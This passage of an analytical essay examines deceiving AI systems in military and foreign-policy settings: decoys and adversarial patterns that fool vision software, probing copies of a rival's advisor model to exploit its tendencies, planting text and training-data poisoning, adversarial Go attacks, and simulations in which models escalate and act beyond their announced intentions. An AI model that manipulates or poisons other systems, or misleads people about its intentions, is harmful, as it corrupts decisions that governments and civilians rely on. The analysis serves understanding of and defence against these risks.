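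The same newspaper describes an inflatable copy of a Kilo-class submarine that satellites photographed at a Sevastopol dock in 2024. Outsiders spotted the fake, but it still added to doubts about Ukraine's claim to have sunk a real Kilo in the port that August. Doubters already thought the boat had been too badly damaged in an earlier strike to be back in service, and the decoy gave them another reason to question what Ukraine had hit. A deceiver can therefore gain even from a decoy that everyone recognises, because it can weaken confidence in true reports.

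Ukrainian forces have used sound as well as visual tricks to deceive Russian forces. Ryan and Singer report that before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, drones dropped loudspeakers playing recorded Ukrainian voices behind Russian lines. Robots then attacked elsewhere. An AI advisor that located troops by counting intercepted voices would have reported soldiers where there were none.

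In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine hid small drones in cabins on lorries, which drove close to Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. The drones then flew out and attacked parked bombers. Singer (2025), in *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*, puts the losses at a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft, while Ukraine claimed to have hit 41. He takes the operation as evidence that surprise is still possible despite satellites, drones and AI. That seems right in general, but the operation is weaker evidence about surprise at the front, since the lorries drove through regions where Russia had much less reason to look for Ukrainian weapons. Still, a camera above a Siberian highway would not have helped much, because it would have accurately recorded a lorry, which a program trained to find launchers would have ignored.

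### Signals that fool software, people or both

Software and people make different mistakes with the same scene. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, describes in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* how US Marines tried to reach a robot that had learned to detect people. Two somersaulted towards it for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them because it had learned what walking people look like. Any human guard would have noticed the box, because the Marines under it were giggling.

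Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East, said in 2024 that the tyres made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. A person would still recognise the bomber. Andrew Du and colleagues (2022) produced the same effect on purpose by placing printed patterns on or near cars, which greatly reduced a program's ability to find the cars in overhead pictures. Such patterns work best against the program they were designed for, and X would rarely have a copy of its rival's. Tyres and somersaults can work without one. In 2023, false positions in the AIS ship-tracking system formed a giant letter Z, the symbol of Russia's invasion, in the Black Sea. Anyone looking at the map could see the hoax, but a program counting ships in each square of sea would have counted the false positions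 as ships.

Conversely, a scene can look right to the eye but not to other sensors. A wooden gun under a net may convince someone studying a photograph, while a program that also receives infrared data never detects any engine heat. Software can also keep comparing images without tiring. At Pokhran in 1998, a program comparing every pair of satellite images might have flagged the disturbed ground that the CIA missed, but also many harmless shadows and goat tracks.

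Whether X has to fool both the software and the human analysts depends on what it wants. To hide something, it may only need to fool the software, because analysts who rely on the software's alerts never open the pictures it doesn't flag. To make the enemy believe in something that isn't there, X usually has to fool both. A false fleet that fools the software triggers an alert, which an analyst will then check. NATO's deception doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, requires that the enemy be able to verify a false story through its own intelligence collection in the time available. Fortitude's planners had to build dummy landing craft that would convince a German pilot with a camera. Planners today may have to fool a detection program that uses heat and radar data, as well as an analyst who might notice that there are no sailors on deck.

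Deception that fools the software but not a human analyst can do the deceiver more harm than not trying, because an analyst who finds tyres on a wing learns that the aircraft matters to its owner. But if the enemy strikes within minutes, nobody may look at the image until afterwards, and fooling the software is enough. Governments are therefore easier to deceive when they want answers faster.

### When merging sensors helps

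The usual reply is that a deceiver can fool a camera, but not a camera, an infrared sensor, a radar and a radio receiver at once. In *Sun Tzu Versus AI*, Tangredi (2021) similarly argues that commercial AI often cannot overcome deceptive data and that the Pentagon should invest in sensors that can.

The launcher example gives a sense of how much this is worth. Add an infrared sensor with the same test results as the camera, and suppose both report a launcher. If X's decoys are unheated, the infrared program will seldom be fooled, and the ratio rises from 3.3 to about 59. But if X heats the decoys so that they fool each program 80 per cent of the time, the ratio is

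$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.05 \times 0.05} \approx 4.2$$

In that case, the second sensor adds almost nothing. An official who began at odds of one to four should now put the odds of a launcher at about even. Software that used the test figures and treated the two reports as independent would multiply her starting odds by 18 twice and give her odds of 81 to one.

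Merging signals helps most against a deceiver who has faked only some of them. The cost of faking the rest depends on the scale. Heaters and radar reflectors are cheap for a few launchers, and the American brigade matched its inflatable guns with radio signals. To fake a fleet preparing a blockade, X would need fuel deliveries, crews with telephones, tugs and radio traffic, all consistent for weeks, which would probably cost more than using the real fleet.

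Deceivers can also exploit the order in which operators use sensors. Satellites that take detailed pictures cover little ground at a time, so operators often point them where ship tracking or radio emissions suggest activity. A deceiver who controls that first cue can draw the other sensors away from the right port and to the wrong one. There they will accurately record what he has staged.

How well merging works also depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. A launcher that shows up on camera but gives off no heat is probably a decoy, so the disagreement is more useful than either reading alone. If the software keeps only the highest score, or discards the cold reading as a fault, it will lose that evidence and send the advisor another high-confidence report of a launcher. Designers can prevent this by having the software report the disagreement, though people will then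 have more alerts to read.

No combination of sensors measures intention. If a state sends its real minelayers to sea every month and calls it an exercise, cameras, radars and receivers will give consistent data about the ships, and the AI advisor will identify them correctly without being able to tell from those data whether the state plans to lay mines. Israeli analysts saw the Egyptian tanks in 1973 but took the buildup for an exercise, and more sensors would only have shown them more tanks.

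## Exploiting the known tendencies of a model

A state that knows how an AI advisor will respond can mislead it without faking anything, for example by sending real minelayers to sea every month. In 1973, Egypt needed months of real exercises to get Israeli analysts used to harmless ones. State X might learn a rival advisor's habits much faster by questioning the commercial model behind it, or a downloaded copy if the developer publishes the model's weights.

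X's analysts could describe a planned crisis to the model as the rival's staff would see it. They could change one true detail at a time, such as whether the ships belong to the navy or the coastguard, and count how often the model recommends waiting, warning or force. X would then run the real crisis with the details that produced the advice it wanted, and everything the advisor read about it could be true.

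A strong tendency would show up quickly. If a model had no preference between two answers, the chance of it giving a particular one at least nine times in ten tries would be only about 1 per cent. Detecting a weaker tendency, such as giving one answer 60 per cent of the time, takes a few hundred questions, which cost very little. No public evidence shows a state doing this, so the case for the danger rests on theory and experiments.

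### A game with two sites

Suppose an attacker will strike one of two ports, North or South, and a defender can guard only one. The attacker wins if he strikes the unguarded port. Before striking, he visibly moves towards one port, for example by gathering ships near it. Let $f$ be the probability that the defender guards that port.

If the attacker moves towards North and then strikes South, he wins whenever the defender has guarded North, which happens with probability $f$. If he strikes the port he moved towards, he wins with probability $1-f$. An attacker who knows $f$ picks the better of the two:

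$$P(\text{attacker wins}) = \max(f,\; 1-f)$$

The defender does best by setting $f$ to one half, for example by tossing a coin, and the attacker then wins 50 per cent of the time whatever he does. The attacker can also guarantee himself 50 per cent by choosing his target at random, so neither can do better against an unpredictable opponent.

If the attacker knows that the defender follows the visible move 90 per cent of the time, he can gather ships near North, strike South and win 90 per cent of the time. If the defender has instead learned to expect tricks and does the opposite of what the move suggests 90 per cent of the time, the attacker can gather ships near North, strike North and win just as often, without misleading anyone about his target. A government that set up its advisor to treat every announcement by X as a lie would therefore be as easy to beat as one that believed them all.

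Real crises are less favourable to the attacker. Ships it gathers near the wrong port are not available at the right one, and the defender may have time to look again. Officials are also harder to predict if they don't always follow the advisor. If they follow it half the time and otherwise choose at random, $f$ falls from 90 to 70 per cent. Secrecy about the advisor keeps the attacker from learning $f$ at all.

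The economist Vincent Crawford studied a richer version of this game in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), using the choice between Calais and Normandy as his example. He wanted to explain why anyone believes a message when a lie is as easy to send as the truth. In the standard theory, two fully rational enemies ignore such messages. Crawford added players of limited rationality. Some senders always tell the truth or always lie, some receivers always believe or always assume the reverse, and the rational players know roughly how common each kind is. In some cases the rational players exploit the simpler ones. In others, the rational players' unpredictability protects everyone, including the simpler players.

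The two-port game shows why both can happen. Suppose a share $m$ of defenders always believe the visible move, and the rest reason carefully and follow it with probability $g$. The attacker cannot tell which kind he faces, so for him

$$f = m + (1-m)\,g$$

If 30 per cent of defenders are believers, the careful ones can bring $f$ down to exactly one half by following the move about 29 per cent of the time. The attacker then gains nothing by lying, although three defenders in ten would believe anything. If 90 per cent are believers, $f$ cannot fall below 0.9 even if every careful defender always does the opposite. (Crawford's own game has unequal payoffs and includes simple attackers too.)

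The careful defenders protect the others only because the attacker doesn't know which kind it faces. If X has questioned a close copy of its rival's advisor, it knows which kind that advisor is. It also matters how many of the rival's decisions start from that advisor, because officials who reason independently can offset its habits only if there are enough of them.

### How steady the tendencies are

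The game assumes that the defender has a consistent tendency, and researchers have run simulated crises to find out whether language models do. The best-known early studies date from 2024 and tested models that developers have since replaced. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let models run invented nations and saw sudden escalation with no reliable pattern, including rare nuclear strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), summarizing what appears to be the same study, notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive and that their choices shifted with the scenario. Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt,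 or running the same prompt again, changed the models' decisions.

A rival could use very little of this, because he needs an opponent whose reactions he can predict. Later, much larger tests do find tendencies. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025) tested seven models from late 2024 on 400 scenarios about crises, interventions, alliances and agreements, with different countries in the decision-maker's place, for a total of 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

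The models also gave different advice to different countries. When the only choices were force or no force, three models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to recommend force when it had two choices, but mostly recommended threatening force when the researchers added that as a third. If current advisors behave similarly, X could encourage caution just by keeping a middle course, such as an offer of talks, visibly open.

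That test is a limited guide to real advice. The questions were all in English, and the models differed significantly from one another only on escalation. The researchers also ran the open models on a setting that always picks the most likely answer, which hides the variation an official would see.

The group's next test dealt with that variation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 151 scenarios about nuclear weapons in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked every question five times with the options in random order and collected 380,560 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of GLM's 23 per cent recommended a threat rather than use. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on crises,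 so models do have distinct average tendencies in a crisis. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons.

X, however, would need to predict the answer to one question, and an average is a poor guide to that. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. If the models' preferences were equally strong on every question, they would have given their most common answer about 84.5 per cent of the time, since $0.845^5 \approx 0.43$. At least four of the five answers would then match on about 83 per cent of questions. The actual figure was 67 per cent, so the strength of preference must vary a lot, from near certainty on some questions to near guessing on others. X has some choice over the circumstances of its crisis, so it would look for ones where the model nearly always gives the same answer.

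### Framing

The 2026 benchmark also included versions of each crisis with a few added sentences, which said that the situation threatened the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models. The advised country mattered again, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be sensible strategy, which their design cannot judge. Whether a tendency is sensible matters little to a manipulator who can predict it.

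*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when primed with coercion. Escalation included military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric and leaving the alliance. Framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. X could use this second effect truthfully by sending coastguard ships to carry out inspections and publishing the legal provision it relies on. But in a real crisis the advisor would also read the neighbour's account of the same inspections, and the experiment doesn't show which framing would influence it more.

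The language of the question can matter as much as its content. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models play a game in which two invented nations compete for a resource and only one has nuclear weapons, and varied only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. X does not choose the language its rival's officials use, and if its analysts rehearse in their own language, they may learn tendencies of the model that the rival's English-speaking officials never see.

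### Restraint until the deadline

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports the experiment closest to a real contest between a predictable player and an opponent who notices. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and Payne gave each a score that the models did not see. Nuclear signalling began at 125, a threat of strategic nuclear attack scored 850, and full nuclear war scored 1,000.

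GPT-5.2 played differently depending on whether a game had a deadline. Without one, it said it would show restraint and did. Its opponents learned that they could safely push further, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. Its median peak on the escalation scale was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

If a rival's advisor behaved like this, X could exploit it without making a false statement. X could lead the advisor to recommend caution by advancing slowly and never setting a date. If X wanted its rival to overreact and lose the sympathy of allies, it could announce a deadline that it meant to keep.

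The evidence for this is thin, however. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. The contrast also rests on 12 games. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen among the 12 at random, all six would have been in deadline games about 3 per cent of the time, and that figure treats the games as independent when they are not really. The rules also gave territory each turn to whichever side escalated further, so restraint was bound to lose.

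That rule may also help explain why the models yielded so little to threats. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. On this evidence, X might be able to steer an advisor towards waiting or using force, but not towards making concessions.

Two of the models exploited trust. Claude did what it announced 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but at the nuclear level most of its moves went beyond what it had announced. Its opponents could see this record and did not adapt. GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint had a similar effect under a deadline, whether or not the model intended it. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude held a commanding lead and took GPT-5.2's earlier unfulfilled threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic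 strike and won outright.

X would be most likely to make the same mistake Claude made in that game, which was to identify a real tendency and then rely on it in circumstances where it no longer held. To avoid this, X would have to rehearse the crisis it planned, including how its rival's position would look in the last few days, and it might not be able to predict that.

### Whether skill removes the weakness

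The best evidence that these habits can persist as models improve comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. The strongest programs have played far better than any human for years, and they learn by playing against themselves, which should expose their weak points.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how the copy would respond to any position, but could not see its internal numbers. X would have similar but less detailed access to a commercial model. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at a strength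 well above the best humans.

The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. More time to calculate helped only partly. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games when it simulated ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on expensive home hardware.

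People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. A government that has consulted an advisor for years without trouble should not conclude that the advisor has no such weakness, because its officials have not been searching for one.

Attackers got around the first repairs to KataGo. An earlier attacker had beaten KataGo, when it played without calculating ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too soon. Wang and colleagues added a rule that blocked this trick completely, but when they searched for attacks again, they found the ring attack. KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original ring attacker lost all 50 games against one of the resulting versions, but after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against that version when KataGo calculated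 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. More training on ring positions stopped the original attacker entirely, but a retrained one won 92 per cent of games, and its extra training used only 8 per cent as much computing as the defence. Nine rounds of alternating attack and repair produced a KataGo that lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had seen. However, a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing as that KataGo, beat it 81 per cent of the time. The third defence, a program with a different type of neural network, was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

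The repairs did make attacks less reliable and increase the computation they required, especially when KataGo had more time to calculate. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make an attack infeasible. But in these experiments the defender had to use many times more computation than the attacker, and the attacker could always adapt to the latest repair.

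How much of this carries over to government advisors is debatable. The Go attackers played huge numbers of games and learned immediately whether each attack had worked. X could ask a model for advice just as often, but it could not learn from the answers whether its blockade would succeed. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that KataGo's blind spot comes from learning only by playing against itself, which is not how language models learn strategy. On the other hand, a Go program faces a limited set of legal moves, whereas an advisor can receive any text, which gives an attacker far more to try. The Go results show that a highly skilled system can still have weaknesses that are easy to exploit, but not whether a particular advisor has one that X could find and use.

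### From the copy to the system in use

X would be rehearsing on a model related to its rival's customised advisor. Go offers some evidence of how well attacks transfer between systems. The researchers' attacker, unchanged, won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy by studying its games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo program run by strangers more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help, and also beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used the strategy against several more programs.

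The exact moves transferred badly, but the idea transferred well once a person understood it. If the same is true of AI advisors, a sentence that reliably sways the commercial model will often fail on the government edition, but a broad habit, such as holding back when there is no deadline, is more likely to carry over. Nobody has published a test of this on a government's own system.

Models in the same family can differ considerably even without customisation. In the 2025 benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B recommended force about 26 percentage points more often than Llama 3.1 70B when both had three options. An attacker who rehearsed on one size of a model could be badly misled about how another size would respond.

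The only public evidence about a classified system is slight, but it points the same way. Jensen and colleagues found that GPT-4o was the least escalatory of the seven models they tested. Yet Wilcox and Metcalf report that in the War College exercise on a Chinese cyberattack, the first advice from Donovan, which ran on GPT-4o, was far more aggressive than the students' final policy. The findings are compatible because the benchmark compared GPT-4o with other models, while the exercise compared it with people. Donovan also answered freely, whereas the benchmark offered fixed options. Still, a foreign analyst who expected cautious advice because of the benchmark would have been wrong in this exercise.

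Governments can also rehearse these attacks, and they have the actual system to test. In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) tested a program that had learned a strategy game by trial and error. They altered what it observed at chosen moments, ranked the alterations by the damage they did, and checked whether the same attacks worked on programs with other designs. Their program was not a language model, and they fed it false observations rather than well-chosen true ones. Testers could use the same method on a language model by changing which true details a crisis description includes.

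The two-port game illustrates how much X can gain from an imperfect copy. Suppose the copy follows the visible move 90 per cent of the time, and X thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the real advisor does too. If an advisor that doesn't share this tendency has none, X can expect to win 74 per cent of the time by feinting. If it has the opposite tendency, X can expect to win 58 per cent of the time. On these figures, X should use a doubtful copy unless the real advisor is more likely than not to have the opposite tendency.

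However, a state cannot play the game a hundred times. If X would lose its fleet in a failed blockade, a 74 per cent chance may not be enough, and X would badly want to know whether the advisor was responding as it had in rehearsals. The planners of Fortitude could read German messages to check whether their deception was working. Without a comparable source, X would see only what the rival government did, and could not tell whether the officials had followed their advisor or ignored it.

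## What changes when the target is a machine

The planners of Operation Fortitude could watch German officers react to their story, but they could not test it on a copy of Hitler beforehand. A state that manipulates an AI advisor is usually in the opposite position, able to test its deception beforehand but unable to watch the advisor react. The table compares deceiving people with deceiving AI advisors on nine features. It applies best to planted text, because using dummy launchers to fool a detection program is much like using them to fool a pilot with a camera.

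| Feature | Deceiving human analysts | Manipulating an AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Double agents, dummy equipment, false radio traffic, forged papers | Web pages, training text, staged signals, true details chosen for their known effect |
| Cost | High for large operations | Low for text, still high for a staged fleet |
| Speed | Often months, to build trust in a source | Days through web search, months or years through training |
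| Feedback | Little rehearsal, sometimes good reports during the operation | Good rehearsal on a commercial model, little sight of the real advisor |
| Precision | One commander and one decision | One question if the manipulator can guess it, otherwise a general tilt |
| Durability | Until events expose the lie, sometimes longer | Until someone removes the page, or through every model trained on the text |
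| Number of victims | The target and anyone he tells | Everyone who uses the model or searches the same web |
| Detection | Checks on the source or the document | Easy for public pages, very hard for text absorbed in training |
| Attribution | Usually plain in wartime | Often unclear, because anyone can publish |

Text is cheap to produce, which will probably tempt more states to try this kind of manipulation. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) observes that commanders have often hesitated to use deception because it takes effort away from the fighting and does harm if the enemy sees through it. Publishing articles takes no ships from X's blockade. Human targets could sometimes judge a story by the resources needed to fake it. German generals believed in the fictitious army group threatening Calais partly because they assumed that the Allies would not waste Patton on a decoy.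 A program that ranks pages by how well they match a question does not measure the effort behind each page.

We have a rough record of what deceiving people achieves, but nobody has a comparable one for AI advisors. In the battles that Whaley compiled, attackers who used neither deception nor surprise inflicted about 1.1 casualties for each one they suffered, according to War on the Rocks. The figure was 1.3 with deception alone, 2.0 with surprise alone and 6.3 with both. Attackers who managed both may have been better armies in other ways, but deception seems to have helped mainly when it led to surprise. A slanted advisor that never changes a decision would likewise be of little use to X.

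### Rehearsal and feedback

Operation Starkey's planners learned that their story was implausible only when the Germans ignored it, whereas X could test a story on a model for an afternoon and discard it if it was weak. But the company running a commercial model would probably have a record of the questions, and questions about several hundred versions of the same blockade might attract attention. X could avoid that risk only by using a model it had downloaded.

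Once the operation starts, X might learn more from a minister's speech that contained a planted detail than from querying public chatbots. Whoever forged the Niger letters could have heard the uranium claim in the State of the Union address. But such evidence usually comes too late for X to adjust its story from day to day, as Garbo's controllers could. X would do better with a story that needs no adjusting, such as a general claim that its navy is defensive.

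### Planted text reaches everyone

Unlike Garbo's messages, which went to German intelligence, an article about X's routine exercise reaches anyone whose software finds it, including X's allies. An ally that had agreed to close its own ports on the 20th might ask its advisor and conclude that X had changed its mind. Frightening stories carry more risk than calming ones. If X exaggerates its missile force to deter its neighbour, a neutral state's advisor may repeat the exaggeration, and that state may join the neighbour's alliance.

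X's own analysts may also absorb the story. The open-source advisors that China's military has requested would also find Chinese propaganda about foreign countries. X could keep a list of the pages it has planted and filter them out, but the list would miss most of the copies if X's wording spread through other people's sites, as Chinese state wording has. X's propagandists would also have to share the list with its AI developers, so more people would know about the deception.

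A country that plants a backdoor in public text could harm itself, because its own developers might train on that text. Anyone who discovered the trigger could then use it against that country.

### More evidence, and more shared mistakes

R. V. Jones's rule that deception becomes harder as the victim gains sources ought to favour machines, because they can read far more than any staff. Suppose that 2,000 reports about X arrive in a day, and 20 of them do not fit an exercise, such as a report that a hospital near the port is clearing beds or that an insurer has cancelled cover. A staff that has time for 200 reports chosen at random has about a 12 per cent chance of missing all 20. A program that reads all 2,000 will see all 20, and it can reread the whole file each morning, which American analysts did not do in 1973.

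Most AI advisors do not use this capacity to read quickly. Software that retrieves the ten passages closest to "Will X blockade its neighbour?" may miss all 20 reports, because none mentions a blockade, and return ten articles about the exercise instead. To benefit from fast reading, a government has to build an advisor that searches for evidence against its first answer.

Mistakes also spread differently when many offices use the same model. Suppose ten offices assess X, and X's story has a 60 per cent chance of convincing any one of them. If they judge independently, the chance that it convinces all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 per cent, so at least one office will almost certainly object. If all ten repeat the same advisor's answer, the chance is 60 per cent. But a shared advisor can be safer when one alarmed office could start a war, because X's story will almost certainly convince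 at least one of ten independent offices.

Human offices were never fully independent, as Israel's reliance on the Concept shows. But the US State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the Niger uranium claim, and it might not have if every agency had taken its summary from the same software.

People are still targets when a government uses an AI advisor. Atlantic Council researchers concluded that humans remain more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power. Defense One (2026) describes research in which users relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, so an official who spots a planted error may still act on it.

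Anyone can investigate public pages, which is how researchers could count the Pravda network's articles. Finding their owner is harder, as with the Kalamazoo Beacon, whereas a captured double agent can often name his employer. Uncertain attribution protects X from retaliation, but it also means a rival may blame X for a mistake that the rival's AI advisor made without any manipulation.

### Who gains

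Geist and Blumenthal argue that AI favours the deceiver. A state that hides its forces knows where they are and can model them in detail, while the state looking for them works from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. Machine learning can also make better fakes by pitting a program that generates false radar or radio signatures against one that tries to spot them, so that both improve. Geist and Blumenthal imagine "fog of war machines", software that would jointly plan decoys, false traffic and the positions of real units.

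*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), recommends that American forces use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the RAND team's version of the fog of war machine would also move troops while no satellite was overhead and reveal some real units to add to the confusion.

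Geist later gave a mathematical reason for doubting that computers can lift the fog, which Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains in a review of Geist's book. More data can rule out wrong pictures of the battlefield, but it also adds to the work of finding the right one. Ship tracking gives a simple illustration. Suppose a satellite passes over $n$ similar ships three times, and software has to decide which dot in each picture is which ship. The number of ways to join the dots is

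$$(n!)^2$$

where $n!$ means $n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$. Ten ships give about 13 trillion possibilities. If X adds five decoys, there are about 130 billion times as many. With three or more pictures, nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly.

Lin points out that this kind of result concerns the worst case. Ships cannot cross an ocean between two satellite passes, so real software rules out most possibilities at once. An approximate answer may also be good enough if its assumptions hold, but a deceiver can try to break them, for example with decoys that move at believable speeds.

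Geist and Blumenthal do not mention that the deceiver's knowledge is also incomplete. X knows its own ships, but not exactly which sensors and programs its rival uses, so it may try to fool the wrong ones. They made their forecast in 2019. Decoys have since worked well in Ukraine, but many were made of wood or rubber, so their success supports the forecast's conclusion more than its explanation.

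Two US Army officers, Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, also favour the deceiver in the Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*. At Cannae in 216 BCE, the Romans could see nearly all of Hannibal's army, but they mistook its deliberately weak centre for an opportunity and marched into a trap. Askew and Salinas conclude that planners must now fool an enemy's AI as well as its commanders. They suggest feeding the AI accurate but misleading data, or overwhelming it with false signals and unfamiliar situations until commanders stop trusting it. The second method undermines the first, because X cannot steer officials through an advisor they no longer trust. The essay's evidence is also two famous successes against people, which shows little about how often deception works or whether it works on software.

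Some analysts think centralised militaries have the most to lose. AI tempts leaders to run a war from one headquarters, and experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) advise using it to support local initiative instead. They think democracies may be better at this. The RAND report, as ScienceBlog describes it, gives a reason not to leave every decision to headquarters, since units at the front know things that headquarters does not. For example, a patrol boat's crew might see that a reported minelayer is a ferry.

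This is plausible, but no published test has compared how centralised and decentralised forces cope with deception. The United States is also an awkward example of decentralisation, since CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes the American staff system as a 200-year-old Napoleonic model that Chinese attacks on decision networks could disrupt. And if every unit consults the same few models, a decentralised military can still make the same mistake everywhere.

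The opposite view is that wider collection and faster comparison expose lies. Resilience Media observes that a force now has to manage its signatures in several domains at once, under constant watch. One account describes how a Ukrainian civilian with a smartphone can expose moving troops within seconds. The strongest argument for this view is that X's story has to hold up against every source X does not control, and software can compare all of them every hour.

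Suppose an advisor watches 100 such sources. If X's exercise is a cover for a blockade, each source has a 5 per cent chance on a given day of contradicting the story. If the exercise is genuine, each has a 1 per cent chance of seeming to contradict it by mistake. At least one contradiction will appear on 99 per cent of days when X is lying, but also on 63 per cent of days when X is honest, so a single contradiction is weak evidence. Three or more will appear on 88 per cent of days when X is lying and 8 per cent when it is honest, so they are 11 times as likely if X is lying. An advisor gains a lot from 100 sources if it counts contradictions and knows how many are normal. If it raises an alarm at every one, officials will soon stop listening. These figures hold only if the sources are independent, and X can undermine that by getting them to copy one another.

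The record so far is mixed. Webcams showed that a reported voyage by HMS Defender was false. Yet Ukraine surprised Russia in the Kursk region in August 2024, on one of the most closely watched fronts in history. *The Illusion of Transparency* credits that incursion with tying down Russian forces for months and drawing in about 12,000 North Korean soldiers. Such cases are a biased sample, because attacks cancelled after the enemy noticed the preparations seldom become famous.

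The French research institute Ifri (2024) concluded that transparency has the advantage in the physical field and opacity has it in the cognitive field. The evidence fits this split better than a general advantage for either side. More sensors and faster software make it harder for X to hide its minelayers or fake a fleet, but they reveal much less about what X intends to do with the minelayers. The deceiver probably also keeps the advantage on subjects with few independent sources, such as a closed port. An AI advisor answers all these kinds of questions, often in equally confident prose.

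### A proposal to poison rivals' data

Some American writers want to use these methods as well as defend against them. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States covertly corrupt the data used to train Chinese and Russian military AI. Their drones might then misidentify American vehicles. Conti wrote in a personal capacity while a graduate student at the Army's law school, and no public evidence shows that the US government has adopted the idea.

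Conti's plan relies on Title 50 of the US Code, which governs covert action, meaning activity intended to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the US government acknowledging its role. The president must approve covert action in a written finding, and the government must notify Congress. Under the plan, intelligence agencies could lead the operation and the Pentagon would supply technical help. The operation could begin in peacetime, before the rival's system reached a battlefield.

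These rules determine who in Washington must approve an operation, but not whether it is lawful under international law. The covert-action statute also forbids operations intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. Public web data poisoned by agents could reach chatbots that Americans use. The ban might not apply, since misleading Americans would be a side effect, but a president would still have to accept that risk. Conti does not discuss this provision, though he acknowledges that the United States relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data and that rivals could retaliate in kind.

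Conti says poisoning takes few resources to carry out and many to defend against. He thinks a compromised engineer inside the rival's programme would be the most effective method, but also the most difficult and risky. Planting data in public sources takes fewer resources, but it also affects people the attacker never meant to reach. Using an insider is more precise, though it is largely traditional espionage and the rival may catch the spy.

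### Responsibility for civilian deaths

Conti recommends following the main principles of the law of armed conflict even in peacetime, when they are not binding. Planners would target only military systems, avoid excessive civilian harm and seek a concrete military advantage. But a program that has learned to mistake American armoured vehicles for buses may also mistake buses for armoured vehicles. Conti expects a rival might blame the United States for civilian deaths, and he recommends careful targeting, ethical oversight and efforts to shape public perceptions in advance.

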